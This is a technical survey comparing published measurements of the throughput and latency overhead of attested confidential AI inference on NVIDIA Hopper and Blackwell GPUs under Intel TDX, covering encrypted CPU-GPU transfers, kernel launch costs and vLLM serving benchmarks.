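# Performance overhead and deployment cost of attested confidential inference

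## How confidential GPU inference works and where it adds cost

Confidential inference means running an AI model on hardware that keeps the machine's operator from reading the prompts, answers or model weights, and that gives a remote user evidence of which software is handling them. Ordinary cloud inference provides no such evidence, and it leaves the prompt readable in the server's memory, where whoever controls the operating system can copy it. Much of the overhead of adding these protections depends on how often data has to cross from one protected part of the machine to another.

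### The protected machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. On the CPU, it takes the form of a confidential VM, a virtual machine that the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines on a shared server) can start and stop but cannot look into. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how TDX protects memory. Data stays unencrypted inside the processor package. When it leaves for main memory, the processor encrypts it with a key that is unique to that VM and held only by the processor, and it checks for tampering when the data comes back. AMD's chips also give each VM its own key. Neither design guarantees availability, because the operator can still shut the machine down.

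A confidential VM blocks all attached devices, including the GPU, from its private memory. This is a small problem for a network card, because software can encrypt the traffic before the card handles it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU, however, must hold code and data in plaintext to compute. NVIDIA addresses this with confidential mode, a GPU setting introduced in its Hopper generation (H100, H200) and continued in Blackwell (B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000). In this mode, a hardware firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by reading its entire 16 MB window of control registers, as an attacker on the host might. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%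 with it on.

Attestation gives the user evidence that these protections are in place, through a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check which hardware, firmware and software the machine started with. During start-up, the driver inside the confidential VM and the GPU perform a key exchange and derive the session keys for their later traffic. The GPU then signs a report with a key that traces back to a secret in its fuses. A verifier checks the certificates, queries NVIDIA's service to see whether any have been revoked, and compares the report's measurements (hashes of firmware and configuration) with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The CPU produces its own report on the confidential VM. If everything matches, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights, and the GPU can start accepting work.

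The check covers only what the machine started, so a user can interpret a hash of the server software only if someone has identified which software has that hash. The user also still has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD.

Attestation adds little overhead once inference is running. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the handshake as "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no latency to individual requests. NVIDIA sells the hardware, but the order of the steps supports this claim, because the verifier finishes before the GPU takes any work and serving a prompt does not require calling it again. Any overhead on individual requests therefore comes from the protected mode. Operators may repeat the check, and NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential computing software (2025) recommend that they do so regularly. How long the check takes is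 less clear. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) excludes attestation and start-up time from its measurements.

### One request, crossing by crossing

A language model handles a request in two phases: prefill, in which it reads the whole prompt, and decode, in which it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each decode step needs the token from the previous step. To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens, the server stores intermediate results in a KV cache, normally in GPU memory. It also batches requests, so that one decode step generates tokens for many users and any fixed overhead of the step is shared among them. Users experience prefill mainly as time to first token and decode as time per output token. Asad and Grunseid report both measures because confidential mode affects them differently.

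Suppose a user sends a prompt and gets 500 tokens back. The client checks the attestation report, then sends the prompt to an endpoint inside the confidential VM over TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, so the host's network card handles only ciphertext. In an ordinary service that uses TLS, the operator can read the prompt as soon as the server decrypts it, but the confidential VM decrypts it in private memory, which the operator can't read. The CPU then turns the text into tokens and places the request in a batch.

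The tokens now have to reach the GPU. On an ordinary server, the GPU fetches them directly from CPU memory. The GPU cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the tokens and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that both the GPU and the host can read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it, checks it and writes the result into the protected region of GPU memory. The cipher, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that each end keeps a count of messages and feeds it into the cipher, so a message replayed by an attacker fails the check. The count also means that messages must be processed in strict order.

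Besides data, the CPU must protect the commands that launch kernels, the many small GPU programs that make up a model's computation. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic 36-layer model that launched about 181 kernels per decode step. At that rate, a 500-token answer needs about 90,000 launches if the CPU sends each one separately. The route these commands take is uncertain. Asad and Grunseid trace them to the GPU System Processor, a microcontroller on the GPU, while Gu and colleagues, who could not see inside NVIDIA's closed CUDA driver, suggest that a different security engine handles them. According to NVIDIA, slower work submission often reduces inference performance more than the lower bandwidth between CPU and GPU does.

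Once the data and commands have arrived, the GPU computes on plaintext at its normal speed. If the model spans several GPUs, they exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection, which Blackwell servers encrypt in confidential mode. At the end of the step, the GPU encrypts the new token and writes it to a bounce buffer. The CPU decrypts the token, sends it to the client and prepares the next step, and the whole loop runs about 500 times.

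| Crossing | What travels | How often | On an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and confidential VM | Prompt and answer | Once for the prompt, then as tokens stream out | Also encrypted |
| CPU chip and main memory | Everything the confidential VM stores there | Continuously, in hardware | Usually plain |
| Confidential VM to GPU, data | Weights at start-up, prompt tokens, any KV cache that the server keeps in CPU memory | At start-up and during serving | Plain |
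| Confidential VM to GPU, commands | Kernel launches | Up to hundreds per decode step | Plain |
| GPU to GPU | Partial results | Repeatedly within a step, if the model spans GPUs | Plain |
| GPU to confidential VM | New tokens | Once per decode step | Plain |

TDISP is a standard for admitting a device into a confidential VM so that it can access private memory directly, without bounce buffers, while hardware encrypts the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect it to perform better because it avoids copying data into and out of shared memory. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them. Gu and colleagues, citing the notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, report that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. They also report that the Linux kernel gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The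 Serialized Bridge*, leave TDISP to future work. Their overhead measurements, like those of Asad and Grunseid, used bounce buffers and may not apply to TDISP.

Even with this overhead, the protection has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver left some control data readable in shared memory, including queue headers and pointers, and that the time a transfer took could give clues to its size. They recommend encrypting the control data and either making transfer times more uniform or adding noise to them. Each of these fixes would add work to transfers between the CPU and GPU.

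### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

The performance papers contradict each other on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. If it does, encrypting every memory access could slow all of the GPU's work, not only transfers in and out. Asad and Grunseid write that data and weights stay encrypted throughout, including "in GPU memory". Yin and Wang write that the GPU's memory is behind a firewall but is not encrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its memory unprotected, and the Blackwell B100 introduces memory encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) states that the weights are in plaintext on both generations.

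The H100, a Hopper GPU, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. In its post introducing confidential computing on the H100, NVIDIA says this memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". The firewall still controls who may read it.

The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. The August 2025 release notes list encryption of transactions with external video memory for the RTX PRO 6000, but not for the B200 or Hopper. This difference is consistent with the hardware, since the RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 memory outside the GPU package, where an attacker could tap the connections. To reach the HBM in the B200 and Hopper, an attacker would have to open the package and probe inside it, which Gu and colleagues place outside the threat model and consider likely to destroy the chip.

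An omission from release notes is weaker evidence than a denial. Nertney and Mandakolathur briefly mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but they are also writing about Hopper, for which NVIDIA has ruled out memory encryption, so the phrase is weak evidence that GPU memory is encrypted.

The papers add little independent evidence on either side. No cloud offered a B100 in confidential mode when *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared, so its claim about that chip is untested. Yin and Wang cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only an H100. Yin and Wang also found that a long chain of matrix multiplications on a B300 ran within about 0.1% of its normal speed. That is consistent with a GPU that has no memory cipher, although a fast enough cipher might produce much the same result. Asad and Grunseid list copies to and from the CPU, commands and NVLink traffic as encrypted boundaries, but not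 GPU memory. They probably used "encrypted" loosely to mean "protected".

The evidence best supports the reading that Hopper and the B200 control access to their memory without encrypting it, that the B300 very likely does the same, and that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory. *CloakLM* is right about the HBM chips but too broad about Blackwell as a whole, and its argument that memory encryption would be prohibitively slow is hard to reconcile with a Blackwell product that has it. Because the HBM chips don't encrypt their memory, their runtime overhead must arise where data enters or leaves the GPU.

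### What counts as overhead

Overhead is the share of throughput lost, or of latency added, when an operator switches confidential mode on and keeps all else equal. Both shares take the unprotected run as their base. With T for throughput and L for latency:

- throughput overhead = (T_off − T_on) / T_off
- latency overhead = (L_on − L_off) / L_off

Overhead is measured against the unprotected server's throughput, so it is smaller than the percentage by which that server is faster. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model runs 70% faster without protection. If the protected server produces 1,000 tokens per second, the unprotected one produces 1,700, so protection reduces throughput by 700 out of 1,700, or 41%. In general, if the unprotected server is faster by a fraction g, the overhead is g / (1 + g). The difference hardly matters for small numbers, since "3% faster" is a 2.9% loss, but "200%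 faster" is a 67% loss.

The same slowdown produces different percentages for latency and throughput. When the server keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and decode takes up most of the time, throughput is roughly inversely proportional to the time per token, so a decode step that takes 50% longer cuts throughput by a third. In NVIDIA's results for a B300 server with 128 simultaneous requests, and 1,024 tokens each for prompt and answer, throughput changed by 7.5% and median time per output token by 8.1%. These figures fit the inverse relationship, since 0.081 / 1.081 is about 0.075. NVIDIA prints both changes with a minus sign, which evidently means "worse", because an actual decrease in time per token would mean that confidential mode made the model faster.

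Asad and Grunseid ran each pair of tests on the same host, disks and GPUs, and changed only the GPU's mode and the type of virtual machine. Their figures therefore include the overhead of both the confidential VM and the GPU's mode. They also rebooted between runs, because earlier jobs can leave a GPU in a state that slows it down. One early run without a reboot showed 16% overhead on a workload whose actual overhead was 2%.

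Measured overhead also depends on the baseline. NVIDIA ran its B300 comparison inside a virtual machine with confidential mode on and off, so the result excludes the overhead of virtualization itself. An operator who now runs models directly on the hardware would incur that overhead as well.

### Where costs can arise

The encrypted link between CPU and GPU can slow both copies and kernel launches. For models that span several GPUs, traffic between the GPUs may add further overhead. Start-up can also take longer because the server has to pass attestation and then load the whole model through the bounce buffers. This delay matters most to services that add machines when demand rises.

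Confidential mode also adds expenses and restrictions that are not measured in tokens per second. It needs particular CPUs and GPUs, so supply may be short, and a cloud provider may charge more for a machine that has them. Staff also need time to meet its software requirements and work around its limits. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes specify versions of the GPU firmware, host kernel, guest operating system and attestation software, and list dozens of programming functions that do not work in the mode. GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data between a GPU and other devices without passing through the CPU's memory, is also unavailable. Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters as well, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Engineers use those counters to find out why a model runs slowly, and to get them back they have to restart the GPU in a development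 mode that lacks the full protection.

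## Microbenchmarks of the encrypted link between CPU and GPU

Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, so researchers have to locate the overhead by timing one operation at a time. A microbenchmark repeats a single operation, such as copying a block of data to the GPU or launching a kernel, with confidential mode off and then on. The difference in time is the overhead for that operation. This isn't enough to predict how much slower a whole service will be, which also depends on how often the serving software performs the operation and whether the GPU has other work to do in the meantime.

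Timing is also harder than usual. NVIDIA (2025) states in its operations guide for confidential computing that the built-in timer in CUDA, its GPU programming platform, is inaccurate in this mode. Asad and Grunseid report that the timer can return negative durations, so they used a clock register on the GPU or measured elapsed time from outside.

Most of the recent figures come from two papers. Yin and Wang tested a server with eight B300s, a smaller one with two RTX Pro 6000s, and a single H200, which they added to check whether the effects were specific to Blackwell. They had the B300 server only for a limited time, so its figures are mostly from single runs, and they draw conclusions only from large differences. The RTX Pro 6000 figures come from longer campaigns with repeated runs. Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight B200s. For their launch tests, they wrote a small CUDA program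 without a serving framework, so that the framework's scheduling could not affect the results. Both pairs ran their confidential VMs on Intel processors with TDX. Since the CPU does much of the extra work, their figures may not carry over to AMD machines.

### Computation on the GPU

Yin and Wang multiplied 8,192 by 8,192 matrices on a B300 GPU. The GPU performed 1,573.7 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,569.8 trillion with it on, or 99.8% of its normal speed. Their long chain of multiplications ran within about 0.1% of normal speed. The chain was a single CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can launch with one command, so the CPU had almost nothing to do during that run and the encrypted link was barely used.

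In Yin and Wang's test of GPU memory, bandwidth for a 1 GiB block fell from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s with confidential mode on. This 9% loss is odd if the B300 leaves its memory unencrypted. If each pass moved the block once, it took about 340 microseconds with the mode off and 373 with it on. The extra 33 microseconds are about what confidential mode adds to starting one or two operations, so the memory itself may be no slower. Yin and Wang don't break the figure down.

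*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) reports a similar result on an H100. Once started, most kernels ran about as fast with confidential computing as without it. The exceptions were kernels that use unified virtual memory, which lets the GPU fetch pages from the CPU's memory as needed. These slowed down drastically because each missing page had to cross the encrypted link while the kernel waited.

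### The CPU's part in a protected copy

All data copied to the GPU takes the same route as the prompt tokens. The CPU encrypts the data into a bounce buffer, and a copy engine on the GPU fetches it over PCIe, the standard connection for devices inside a server, and decrypts it. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for hiding encryption delays on the H100, adds that the CPU never sends the cipher's message count with the data. So if the CPU encrypts a block as message 8, the GPU can't decrypt it until message 7 has arrived.

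The GPU's copy engines have AES hardware, according to Gu and colleagues, while the CPU runs the cipher in software, through the OpenSSL library. The CPU processes the data in chunks. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU, they counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, a size that matches the bounce buffer's.

Encryption also changes when the copy function returns. On an ordinary server, the CPU can queue a copy and move on to other work. Tan and colleagues found that a call to copy 32 MB to an H100 returned after 1.4 microseconds with confidential mode off and after 5,252 microseconds with it on. The ratio of these times overstates how much the copy itself slowed, because moving 32 MB takes about 600 microseconds even without protection. With protection on, the call held up the CPU until encryption finished. Yin and Wang found that calls on Blackwell also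 blocked the CPU, even in the copy mode that is supposed to leave it free.

### How much bandwidth remains

The table gives the speed of large copies from the CPU to the GPU. Where the papers specify the number of contexts (a context is a program's own workspace on the GPU), the speeds are for one context.

| GPU | Measured by | Mode off, GB/s | Mode on, GB/s | Share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
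| H100 SXM | Tan and colleagues | 55.3 | 5.8 | 11% |
| H100 NVL | Yang and colleagues | – | 3.0 (peak) | – |
| H200 | Yin and Wang | 55.3 | 10.0 | 18% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 51.6 | about 10, or 3.5 | 19%, or 7% |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Yin and Wang | – | 11.5–11.7 | – |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | 55.5 | 11.3 | 20% |

The H100 figures are now mainly of historical interest. When NVIDIA introduced the feature, it gave a speed of roughly 4 GB/s and named the CPU's encryption speed as the limit. Protected copies have since become two to three times faster, but the newer GPUs probably account for little of the gain, because the H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and is nearly as fast as the B300 at these copies. Differences between hosts are a likelier explanation. Yang and colleagues, who reported the lowest figure, held their CPU at 2.1 GHz to keep the measurements stable. Software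 also affects the speed. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5 or newer because it encrypts faster on processors with wide vector instructions.

Asad and Grunseid give two conflicting speeds for the B200. Their tests of copy size and thread count both reached about 10 GB/s, the figure they use in their advice to operators. But in a passage on GPU-to-GPU traffic, they put protected copies to the GPU at 3.5 GB/s, against 51.6 GB/s without protection. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure could come from smaller copies, since their own tests pass through 3.5 GB/s between 64 and 256 KB, or from a different copying method. The 10 GB/s figure has better support because they show how speed varies with copy size, and because it is close to what Yin and Wang measured on three other GPUs.

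Copy size makes a large difference. On the B200, copies of 4 KB moved at only 0.13 GB/s, copies of 64 KB at 1.86, copies of 1 MB at 7.2 and copies of 64 MB at 9.6. A formula with two terms fits all six sizes that Asad and Grunseid tested to within about 8%:

time per copy ≈ 30 microseconds + size / (10 GB/s)

For copies smaller than about 300 KB, the fixed 30 microseconds exceed the time needed to move the data. Decode copies are much smaller than that. With 128 requests in a batch, the new tokens from one step take up about 512 bytes, which would take 0.05 microseconds to move at 10 GB/s. The fixed time per copy therefore matters for producing tokens, and bandwidth matters for larger transfers such as loading a model or moving its KV cache.

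### Why more streams do not help and more contexts do

Programmers normally speed up copying by using several streams. A stream is a queue of GPU operations that run in order, and operations in different streams can overlap. On the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang found that adding streams in confidential mode achieved nothing. Their multi-stream test stayed at 4.9 to 5.0 GB/s however many they used. (The same GPU reached more than 11 GB/s in their sustained-copy test, so only the trend within each test is comparable.)

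Small copies behaved the same way. Going from one stream to sixteen cut the time per 32-byte copy to the CPU from 17 to 13 microseconds with protection off, but only from 40 to 39 with it on. On the H200, the times were 35 and 34, so the effect already existed on Hopper.

Adding contexts increased total bandwidth. Each context has its own memory and queues, and separate programs normally have separate contexts. On the RTX Pro 6000, bandwidth rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24 contexts. On the B300, the best result with several processes was 34.2 GB/s to the GPU (62% of normal) and 40.0 GB/s back (70% of normal).

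Yin and Wang infer from this pattern that all copies within a context share a small, fixed pool of secure copy channels and have to take turns. They call the link a "serialized bridge". The encryption scheme makes this plausible because, according to Gu and colleagues, each secure channel on the H100 has its own pair of message counters, one for each direction. Messages within a channel must therefore stay in order, while separate channels can advance independently. However, Yin and Wang observed the queueing only from outside and could not see how the driver or the copy engines assign work to channels.

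Asad and Grunseid ran a related test on the B200, adding CPU threads within a single context. Copies to the GPU ran at 10.2 GB/s with one thread and with four, then fell to 7.8 GB/s with eight and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They conclude that only about one CPU core can encrypt for each GPU at a time, and that only adding GPUs increases bandwidth. Their test doesn't establish the second claim, because they never tried a second context. Unless the B200 differs from the other Blackwell GPUs, the one-core limit applies to each context rather than to the whole GPU.

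NVIDIA limits how many contexts can exist at once because the number of secure channels is limited. Its release notes for Hopper set the maximum at 18, but its newer guide says the maximum depends on the system. Contexts are also slow to set up. Yin and Wang needed 5.2 seconds to create eight. A serving program normally keeps a model's weights and KV cache in one context per GPU, so extra contexts are more useful for bulk loading than for the small copies in each decode step.

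### Whether encryption speed sets the limit

To test whether faster encryption would shorten each copy even if copies have to take turns, Yin and Wang disabled some of the processor instructions that OpenSSL uses. Disabling AES-NI and PCLMUL, which speed up encryption and the calculation of the tag, cut total bandwidth in both directions from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the CPU's encryption is part of the path. Disabling only the wider versions of those instructions, which process several blocks at once, reduced bandwidth by just 3.4%. They conclude that bandwidth is limited by the secure channels and the fixed overhead of each crossing, rather than by raw encryption speed.

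That conclusion holds less well for a single context. One context on the B300 reached 11.3 GB/s in one direction and 12.1 GB/s in the other, or about 23 GB/s in total. A test running at 40.4 GB/s must therefore have used several contexts, with several cores sharing the encryption. The other papers suggest the opposite conclusion for one context. Asad and Grunseid found that the cipher kept a core busy 77% of the time during large copies, and that a single core could encrypt at no more than 13.9 GB/s. On the H100, Yang and colleagues measured copies at 3.03 GB/s and AES-GCM at 3.36 GB/s, so encryption appears to be the main bottleneck.

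The results are consistent with each context using about one core for encryption at a time. The speed of that core would then largely determine how fast a single context can copy, and the number of contexts would determine how many cores can work in parallel. Faster encryption should speed up large copies within one context but do little for small ones, where the cipher takes only a fraction of the time.

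### Fixed costs of small operations

The papers give several fixed costs, from 3 microseconds to more than a thousand. They look contradictory until one checks what each researcher timed.

| Operation | GPU | Mode off, µs | Mode on, µs | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit one kernel | B200 | 3.45 | 15.7 | One command from the CPU |
| Wait for the GPU to finish | B200 | 1.62 | 1.67 | Synchronization alone |
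| Set up the cipher, copies up to 64 KB | B200 | – | 3–6 | Encryption only, a part of the copy |
| Copy 32 bytes to the GPU | H100 | 1.43 | 14.9 | Until the call returns |
| Copy 32 bytes to the CPU | Blackwell | 17 | 40 | One copy |
| Copy into memory already set aside | B300 | 25.1 | 31.0 | One copy within a serving program |
| Set aside new memory and copy to the GPU | B300 | 31.7 | 1,389 | Both steps within a serving program |

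Asad and Grunseid measured the extra 12 microseconds per kernel and attribute them to the encrypted path for commands. Their figure of "3.5×" is correct for the added time, but the whole submission takes about 4.6 times as long. Yang and colleagues also found slower launches and longer queues on the H100, and *Confidential LLM Inference* lists launch delay and encrypted transfers as the main sources of overhead on that GPU. The 12 microseconds are a minimum, since a launch took about 31 microseconds when Asad and Grunseid repeated the measurement with all eight GPUs in one confidential group.

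At 0.13 GB/s, a 4 KB copy takes about 31 microseconds. Setting up the cipher takes 3 to 6 microseconds of that, so encryption accounts for roughly a tenth of the copy time. The rest is presumably spent staging the data and sending the command to the copy engine.

Copies take longest when the program first allocates new memory. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured an average of 1,389 microseconds for these copies and 31 microseconds for copies into existing memory. Tan and colleagues timed a 32-byte call at 15 microseconds on the H100. These measurements don't support Yin and Wang's claim that every crossing to the GPU requires roughly 330 microseconds of setup, even for 32 bytes. Yin and Wang acknowledge that they inferred the 330 from timings inside the VM without tracing the driver. It is best read as a rough estimate for copies with a new allocation, which took about four times as long on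 average.

### From launches to a decode step

A fixed cost per launch becomes important when the CPU launches many kernels for every token. Asad and Grunseid worked this out for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on one B200. They served it with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and a batch of eight requests. vLLM records most of a decode step in CUDA graphs but splits the recording at every attention layer, so the CPU still submits about 185 commands per step:

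185 submissions × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Without protection, the server produced 1,772 tokens per second. A step yields one token for each of the eight requests, so each step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.5 milliseconds. In confidential mode, the server produced 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.8 milliseconds. The measured increase of about 2.3 milliseconds is very close to the prediction. Steps took about 50% longer, which cut throughput by a third. The cipher used only 0.5% of CPU time during the run, so bulk encryption can't explain the slowdown.

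The added time should stay about the same as the batch grows, while the step itself gets longer because the GPU has more requests to process. If L is the normal step time in milliseconds, latency overhead is 2.2 / L and throughput overhead is 2.2 / (L + 2.2):

| Normal step, ms | Step with protection, ms | Latency overhead | Throughput overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 6.7 | 49% | 33% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 22% | 18% |
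| 15 | 17.2 | 15% | 13% |
| 30 | 32.2 | 7% | 7% |

Asad and Grunseid project from the formula that latency overhead will fall toward 15% at production batch sizes, where a step takes about 15 milliseconds. The formula also suggests why faster GPUs can show a larger percentage loss: they shorten L but don't reduce the fixed overhead.

The formula assumes that every launch adds its full cost to the step. Often it doesn't, because the CPU can submit the next kernels while the GPU is still working on earlier ones. Yang and colleagues allow for this in their model of a program's running time:

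P = (1 − α) T_copy + Σ (launch + wait before next launch) + Σ (1 − βᵢ)(queue + execution) + T_other

Here α is the share of copying that overlaps with other operations, and βᵢ is the share of kernel i's time that overlaps with launches. Launches can overlap with long kernels, but short kernels finish before the next command arrives, so the CPU's launch speed limits the overall speed. In the Qwen example, 185 protected submissions at 15.7 microseconds take 2.9 milliseconds, which is less than the 4.5 milliseconds of the normal step. Much of the added time could therefore have disappeared if the CPU had been able to submit commands far enough ahead. The close match between prediction and measurement means that there was almost no overlap, or that some other delay happened to be about the same size. Yin and Wang attribute most of the slowdown they measured in vLLM to small copies.

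The synthetic 36-layer model gives a more direct check, because Asad and Grunseid controlled every launch in it. When the CPU launched each of its roughly 181 kernels separately, confidential mode lengthened a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. The increase is about 20 microseconds per launch, well above the 12 they use in the formula. When they recorded the whole step as one CUDA graph, confidential mode added only 0.09 milliseconds. The number of separate launches clearly matters, but 12 microseconds underestimates the added time for at least some of them.

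## Serving benchmarks on a single GPU

A serving benchmark tests a complete server instead of a single operation. A load generator sends it prompts, the server batches them and streams back the answers, and the researcher compares throughput and delay with confidential mode off and on. When the model fits on one GPU, no data moves between GPUs, so any slowdown comes from the link between CPU and GPU or from the confidential VM.

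Researchers who ran serving software as shipped have measured throughput losses from zero to almost 60%. The loss depends largely on how long a decode step takes without protection and on whether the server normally prepares the next step while the GPU runs the current one.

### Early results on Hopper

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) served three models with vLLM on an H100 and an H200, using prompts from a collection of real chats. The table shows their results for one request at a time. The last column, calculated from the speeds, is the time confidential mode added to each token.

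| Model | GPU | Mode off, tokens/s | Mode on, tokens/s | Throughput loss | Added per token, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 132.4 | 123.3 | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Phi-3 14B | H100 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 4.6% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | H100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | none | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H200 | 132.8 | 121.0 | 8.8% | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 14B | H200 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | H200 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.3% | 5.6 |

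Zhu and colleagues conclude that the overhead shrinks as models grow and is close to zero for the 70B model. But that model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, well below the six per second that they consider necessary for comfortable reading. To fit it on one GPU, they had compressed its weights to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library. The compressed weights take up about 35 GB, which the H100 can read from its memory in roughly 9 milliseconds, yet each token took about 400 milliseconds. An extra half-millisecond adds only about 0.1% to that time. On the H200, the 70B model lost more time per token than the smaller models did, but the loss was still only 2.3%. If a better-tuned server had produced 20 tokens per second with the same added time, the loss would have been about 10%.

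They also report that longer sequences reduce the overhead, but the differences are small. On the H100, the 8B model's overhead was 7.2% with sequences of up to 100 tokens and 6.7% with sequences of 501 to 1,500. On the H200, the 14B model's overhead increased from 5.7% to 6.4%. For the two smaller models, the overhead in time to first token was 18 to 26%, or 5 to 11 milliseconds, which is too little for a user to notice.

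*Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, found similar losses on an H100 rented from Microsoft Azure. Llama 2 7B, again on vLLM, lost between 4.4% and 7.5% of its throughput, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a private chat prototype from Stanford, which they also ran on a confidential H100 in Azure. Confidential mode added just under 1% to latency for a 32B model with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, but at batch sizes of 4 to 16 it slowed an 8B model by 4.6% and a 3B model by 28.5%. They conclude that models above 10B lose almost nothing, but their only evidence for this is the 32B model. Overhead increased significantly at batch sizes of 32 and above, which is the opposite of the ETH result, and they don't explain why.

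### Larger losses on the same generation

Newer tests on Hopper found higher overhead. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, served Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks (experts) for each token, or about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. Throughput on the protected server was 15.0% lower for Mistral and 17.5% lower for Qwen than on the unprotected server. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as percentages of the protected server's throughput.

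In their tests, protection raised the average time to first token by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen, from 280 and 395 seconds respectively. The load generator sent Mistral 10 requests per second, but the server could finish only about 1.5, so nearly all of the wait was queueing. The percentages therefore show how much longer the queue gets when the server is slower, and are a poor measure of the delay that protection adds to a single request.

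Wang and colleagues also ran a test that kept a fixed number of requests in progress, and repeated it three times at each level. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 10 to 17%. With Qwen, the server in confidential mode reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests. Without confidential mode, throughput kept rising up to 40 simultaneous requests and reached 1.01 requests per second. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds with confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential server had reached its limit. An operator who tests only at light load could therefore buy too few machines. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

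Wang and colleagues describe the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as more sensitive to confidential mode, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. Qwen has more total parameters than Mistral-7B, but it does less computation per token and generated each answer faster, so a given delay takes up a larger share of its time. In the overloaded test, confidential mode added about 2.9 milliseconds per token for Qwen and 4.6 for Mistral. The Mistral figure is about eight times what Zhu and colleagues measured with an 8B model and one request in progress. Wang and colleagues did not profile the server, so they can't say which part of it caused the delay.

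The highest losses on Hopper appear in a test of EnclaveX, a platform for running AI applications inside TEEs. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) served Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software, and stored the weights and KV cache in an 8-bit format. As they raised the batch size from 1 to 64, the throughput overhead fell from 62.8% to 35.0% and the increase in time per token from 73.9% to 35.2%.

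These numbers are inconsistent if both are relative to the unprotected run, because a server that loses 35.0% of its throughput needs about 54% more time per token, not 35.2%. They are consistent if the throughput percentages measure how much faster the unprotected server was. The actual losses would then be about 26 to 39%, still several times the 8.8% that Zhu and colleagues found for the same model on the same type of GPU. A faster baseline is a likely reason. The 8-bit weights halve the data the GPU reads for each token, and TensorRT-LLM compiles the model for the specific GPU, so the unprotected server probably had much shorter steps. EnclaveX itself added no measurable delay beyond that of the confidential VM and GPU.

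Schambach and colleagues also timed attestation of the confidential VM and the GPU, and found that it took 1.2 seconds on average over 100 attempts. That is close to a minimum, because the verifier ran on the same machine and skipped some of the checks on their pre-production processor. Attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat in the Stanford prototype, which had to contact Azure's and NVIDIA's services.

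### Stock software on Blackwell

Yin and Wang served five models on one B300 with vLLM's default settings. The last column shows the added time, which is the number of simultaneous requests divided by throughput with confidential mode on, minus the same figure with it off. This calculation assumes 128 simultaneous requests in each row, although Yin and Wang state that number only for Gemma 4 31B.

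| Model | Type | Mode off, tokens/s | Mode on, tokens/s | Throughput loss | Added per token, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests/s | Mixture-of-experts | 1,193 | 1,180 | 1.1% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dense | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14% | 9.0 |
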